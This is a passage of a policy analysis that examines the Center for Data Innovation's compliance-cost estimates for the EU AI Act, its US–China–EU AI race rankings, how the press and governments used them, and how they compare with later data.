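Mueller said that €400,000 would consume about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. But most of this is a one-time expense, and on the same assumptions the cost in later years would be €71,400, or about 7% of profits. A Commission official also told Tech Monitor that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices and was for companies with 100 employees, whereas Mueller applied it to companies with up to 50.

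The Commission had left quality management systems out of its own cost estimate. Its staff argued that most companies that make AI already have such a system, and that counting the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Mueller defended his figures by saying that they included this cost. That is a fair defense of the €400,000 figure but not of the €31 billion one, because the 17% is based on items such as record-keeping and human oversight, not on a quality management system.

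His argument that the Commission's assumption favored established companies was stronger. A maker of medical devices that has sold products for twenty years will have its procedures in place, while a start-up with a new hiring tool may have none. CEPS accepted that these costs were relevant for small firms, though a company pays the full amount only once. The €400,000 is therefore a reasonable worst case for a newcomer with a high-risk product, but a poor estimate of what a typical small business would pay.

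The Commission said that Mueller had ignored the law's benefits, including public trust that would encourage companies to adopt AI. Mueller answered that there was no evidence that a "trust gap" existed or explained Europe's lack of successful AI start-ups. That is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' claim six months earlier that distrust of AI was the EU's biggest challenge. If Europeans do distrust AI that much, Mueller should have addressed the Commission's hope that rules would reassure them instead of denying that the problem exists.

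In the Center's December 2021 paper *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the law's definition of AI was broad enough to cover a great deal of ordinary software. Haataja and Bryson wanted a broad definition because they thought a law that listed particular techniques would reward companies for switching to obscure ones to escape it.

### The figures in later debates, and the Digital Omnibus

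*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the AI Act, still cites both figures after the criticism. It gives €400,000 as the upper estimate for bringing a system into compliance, and it correctly describes the 17% as a cost for the systems that the law affects.

In March 2026 Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, published an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She wrote that compliance could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits, figures that both appear in Mueller's study. But the article also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, less than a third of what Mueller had predicted for 2025.

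By then the European Commission had partly changed course. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It said its consultations had revealed delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess AI systems, as well as a lack of guidance, compliance tools and technical standards for the high-risk requirements. It warned that these delays could significantly raise costs and slow innovation.

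The Commission's argument resembles the Center's but is narrower. The Commission worried that companies would have to follow rules before being told how, whereas the Center thought the rules themselves were a mistake. There is also little reason to credit the Center with the change. Draghi and DIGITALEUROPE were pressing for delay too, and the Commission cited feedback from the companies and authorities that had to apply the law.

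Besides a delay, Bonefeld-Dahl asked lawmakers to leave machinery and medical devices mainly to the safety laws that already cover them. She described a manufacturer whose production lines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. She doesn't name the company, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Neither Mueller nor CEPS measured this kind of loss, since a company that gives up on a product has no costs for making it comply.

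## How the rankings were used in talk of an AI race, and where the three stand in 2026

In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation considered the AI race only partly zero-sum, meaning that one country's gain is not always another's loss. Among the benefits that cross borders, it cited Google's use of an AI tool in rural India to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

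The Center also gave China thirteen recommendations, several of which would have made it a stronger competitor. It urged the government to pay for at least 1,000 AI doctorates, set up new national AI laboratories and have universities teach AI chip design. This advice suggests that the Center did not see AI purely as a contest with China. Other recommendations were closer to American trade complaints, such as that China should stop forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, stop stealing intellectual property and loosen its limits on sending data abroad.

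In the 2021 update, Castro and McLaughlin wrote that the Chinese government had made AI a top priority and that the EU and the United States should respond. They gave China no advice, but wanted allied countries to share health and environmental data, run prize competitions and work together through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which the G7 countries had launched in 2020. The Center for Data Innovation told the incoming Biden administration to keep GPAI to its "original mission" of helping allies compete with China, and not to let it "devolve into an EU-inspired project to globally regulate AI".

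That is an odd account of GPAI's mission, since two other descriptions of the group don't mention China. One sentence earlier, Castro and McLaughlin had described it as a group for the responsible development of AI in line with democratic values. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2021 report, quotes GPAI's goal as "bridging the gap between the theory and practice of AI".

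### What the press kept and what it dropped

Most coverage of the rankings got the order and the scores right, and left out the per-worker score, on which the EU beat China.

In August 2019 VentureBeat printed all three scores and noted that the EU had come second in four of the six categories, but didn't mention that it also came second overall after the Center adjusted for the size of the workforce. VentureBeat added that the winners of an "AI arms race" could gain a large economic advantage, though the Center had counted researchers and start-ups, not weapons. The New Economy's *US leads AI race but China is hot on its heels* ended by calling it a race with "only two main competitors", although the EU was in the top two on the per-worker score.

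BigDATAwire's *U.S., China Jockey for AI 'Lead'* (2019) wrongly reported that, according to the Center, the EU was paying an "economic price" for staying on the sidelines of the AI race. The Center had written this about the previous wave of digital technology, which produced Google, Amazon and Facebook. The article also quoted the analyst James Kobielus, who had argued earlier that year that no count of funding, patents or start-ups can settle who leads in AI.

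ACM SIGAI's 2019 blog post *AI Race Matters* did include the per-worker result, because it reprinted the Center's whole summary. SIGAI is the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists.

Coverage of the 2021 update was much the same. AIwire's *U.S. Leads World in AI, But Here Comes China* (2021) gave the scores and repeated the warning that bans on facial recognition or hiring algorithms would help China, again without the per-worker result. In *U.S. Leads in Global AI Race while China Is Closing the Gap*, the website Chinascope copied several paragraphs of the findings, including the one with the headline scores but not the next one, which has the per-worker scores. The trade magazine Supply Chain Management Review used the ranking in an article about China as a challenge for global supply chains. European Business Review reposted a story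 from the news site Euractiv that included the advice that Europe should offer larger tax incentives for research and expand its public research institutes.

Journalists weren't solely responsible, since the press release from ITIF (2019) opened with the absolute order and scores, even though the report gave the per-worker result on its first page. Castro (2021) used a blunter headline, *EU Drops Behind in the Global AI Race*, and wrote that the EU was faltering while China mounted a strong challenge.

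The scores don't support the headline's claim that the EU had dropped behind. Between the two editions the EU lost 0.2 points and China lost 0.3, so the distance between them hardly changed, and both fell slightly further behind the United States. Castro had a better case if he was counting indicators, since the EU gained on the United States in only a little over a quarter of those the Center updated, far fewer than China did.

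### Did governments use the rankings?

Official use of the rankings is much harder to document than press coverage. The Congressional Research Service report, published about four months after the update, doesn't cite the Center for Data Innovation in its section on international competition in AI, where one would expect a citation. That section cites the National Science Board for the claim that the United States and China lead, and a Georgetown University research center on Chinese government spending.

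A special committee of the European Parliament published recommendations in 2022 for catching up with the United States and China. *Parliamentary committee lays out recommendations for the EU to catch up*, in Research Professional News, illustrated Europe's weakness with a European Investment Bank figure that the EU attracts only 7% of global AI investment. PYMNTS, a payments news site, described the United States as ahead and China as second but catching up, the same order the Center had found. This is weak evidence of the Center's influence, because anyone who looked at investment figures, such as those the European Commission published in 2018, would have reached the same order.

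Axel Voss, the committee's lead member, argued in Parliament that Europe should take the chance to set global standards. He said that if Europe lost its leadership position, it would have to accept the status of "digital colonies". The Center had used the same idea of a race to argue that Europe should regulate less, so people who accepted the idea could still disagree about policy.

The White House made the race framing more official in July 2025, when it titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Trump had already made American leadership in AI federal policy by executive order six months before the Center's first ranking came out, so this framing need not have come from the Center.

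The framing was also widespread in the press. In August 2020, Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number that described AI as a competition had grown, but their share of all AI articles had shrunk. The Center for Data Innovation's reports were a small part of the talk of an AI race, and nobody has shown that they changed a government's views.

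### The objections to calling it a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even if no race exists, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. The same year, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned in *Foreign Affairs* against zero-sum thinking about the United States and China, whose AI researchers and companies depend on one another. In 2021 the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued that the race to AI had also set off a race to regulate it, in which governments hope to write the rules that others adopt.

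Imbrie, Kania and Laskai wrote in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that no single formula can determine who is "winning". Two months after the Center's update, Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021) used the same kinds of data as the Center and found that trends in research, talent and funding offered an opening for collaboration between the United States and China as well as competition.

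The objections about conflict mostly do not apply to the Center. None of its 30 indicators measures military AI, so the scores are not evidence for or against the Center's warning to countries that neglect military AI.

The economic argument has a different problem, which is that the Center doesn't compare what Europeans lose as producers with what they gain as users in either report. Without that comparison, it can't show that third place makes Europeans poorer. One country's market share can grow only if another's shrinks, but a country can become richer without making others poorer. If American companies take a larger share of a growing market, European companies may still sell more than before, and European hospitals and factories that buy American software may also do better. The patients in rural India benefited from a tool that no Indian company had built.

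The worry about cutting corners does apply to one passage, the 2021 warning about American bans. Almost any safeguard slows somebody down, so the same argument could be made against it, however serious the harm it prevents. Castro and McLaughlin dismissed the concern about bias and civil liberties as "misguided" in half a sentence, which isn't enough support for a claim that would decide whether the bans are justified.

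People who think the rivalry is real have a good reply, at least to the economic objection. Users benefit from foreign technology only as long as foreigners will sell it to them. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times since. The Center had warned in 2019 that forced technology transfers and intellectual property theft endangered China's access to Western chips, though Washington mainly gave military reasons when it acted. Europeans who buy their AI from American companies also have some reason to consider that they could lose access to it.

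The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, reported stronger claims about the race from a congressional hearing. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said it was essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the committee that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century.

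Both governments plan for a contest, and calling it something else won't stop them. But Alperovitch's claim also depends on a lead in AI turning into a lasting advantage before the other side catches up, and people disagree about whether it would.

Talk of an AI race also makes it easy to overestimate a rival. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people had estimated that the Chinese government spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. The Georgetown estimate for 2018 was a few billion dollars, similar to the roughly $5 billion that American agencies spent in 2020.

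Even critics of an AI race find its vocabulary hard to avoid. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted the EU to help avert an AI arms race, but introduced the subject as a "high-stakes global contest". It proposed that the EU keep strict rules and pair them with an aggressive industrial policy, including support for European AI companies and investment in infrastructure. Most of the Center's 2019 advice to Europe was also about spending and building, so the two would disagree mainly about the rules.

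### The forecasts and the evidence

In 2021 the Center expected the EU to stay third and predicted that China would eventually close the gap with the United States unless policy changed significantly. In August 2024 Hodan Omaar wrote for ITIF that it was only a matter of time before China caught up. Neither forecast about China has a date, so both are hard to prove wrong.

So far the rankings look reasonable. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the American ones. Europe is a distant third in developing leading models.

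Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, covers AI models, which the Center left out. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported the Index's count of notable models for 2024 and said the American lead in quality was shrinking quickly. The last two rows below are this report's own calculations, using the workforce sizes implied by the Center's 2019 figures.

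| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of the three-way total | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Models per 100 million workers | 24.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

In the Center's reports, whether China or the EU came second depended on whether the figures were adjusted for size. In the last row, which counts notable models, China is ahead of Europe both in total and per worker. But the numbers are small, and two more European models would have reversed the per-worker result. The count also depends on a judgment about which models are notable.

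Like the Center's figures, these have been quoted without context. *AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), opened with the same three numbers as the foundation models that each region "has produced", as if they were all-time totals, though they apparently cover only 2024. Its introduction also described the EU as leading the AI race with policies such as the AI Act, which is close to Smuha's point that regulation has become a race of its own.

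The American lead in private AI investment has grown. In the Center's figures for 2019, American AI companies raised about 2.5 times as much as Chinese ones. Stanford's AI Index reported private investment for 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. The two sources define investment differently, but not by enough to explain a change of that size. China nevertheless narrowed the gap in AI models over the same period. Venture capital and private equity funding was one of the Center's most heavily weighted indicators, but it was a poor guide to how quickly China would catch up. It excludes government money and doesn't measure how well companies use what they raise.

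The EU's share of AI investment seems to have barely changed. Based on the Center's figures, the EU without Britain had about 6% of the three regions' AI funding in 2019. Later estimates are similar, although neither measures quite the same thing: the European Investment Bank put the EU at 7% of global investment, and Bruegel put it at 6% for the first half of 2024. The Center was right that Europe would not catch up, at least on investment.

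The Center's index is most out of date on computing power, which Alperovitch called the most important input to winning. The index gave hardware 10 of its 100 points, including 2 for the number of supercomputers in the world's top 500. China had 214 of these in 2020 and the United States had 113. A reader who took that count as a measure of computing power for AI would have put China well ahead, but American export controls make sense only if the United States leads in the chips that matter most.

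### Do other indices give the same order?

Federal Reserve economists (2025) compared several widely cited AI indices and found the United States consistently at or near the top, with Britain close behind. China's rank varied a good deal between indices. The economists saw rapid Chinese gains in research and adoption but were less sure about China's infrastructure. They thought other advanced economies had more trouble than the United States attracting investment and building computing power.

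Britain's strong showing is awkward for the EU, which can no longer count British strengths as its own.

The EU does better when an index includes more of its strengths. The European Commission (2022) counted AI services and robotics in its AI Watch Index and found the EU to be a frontrunner in both. The EU was also second in papers at international AI conferences, with about half as many as the United States. China was strong in new patents, but the Commission's researchers noted that Chinese policies had inflated the number of patents and lowered their quality. The Center had largely avoided this problem by counting only highly cited patents and international applications. China and the EU were nearly level in international applications.

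The Commission has an obvious interest in finding European strengths, and the Center has an interest in finding European overregulation. Neither needed to falsify anything to do so, because robotics and venture funding are both real parts of AI.

*AI competitiveness*, a fact sheet from the German Economic Institute (IW Köln), compares the same three regions on people's skills to use AI, society's openness to it, infrastructure and AI development, with up to three indicators for each. Only 60% of Europeans had basic digital skills in 2025, against an EU target of 80% for 2030. The Center's talent category covers researchers but doesn't measure ordinary people's skills. If a shortage of those skills is what keeps European companies from using AI, amending the GDPR would do little to change that.
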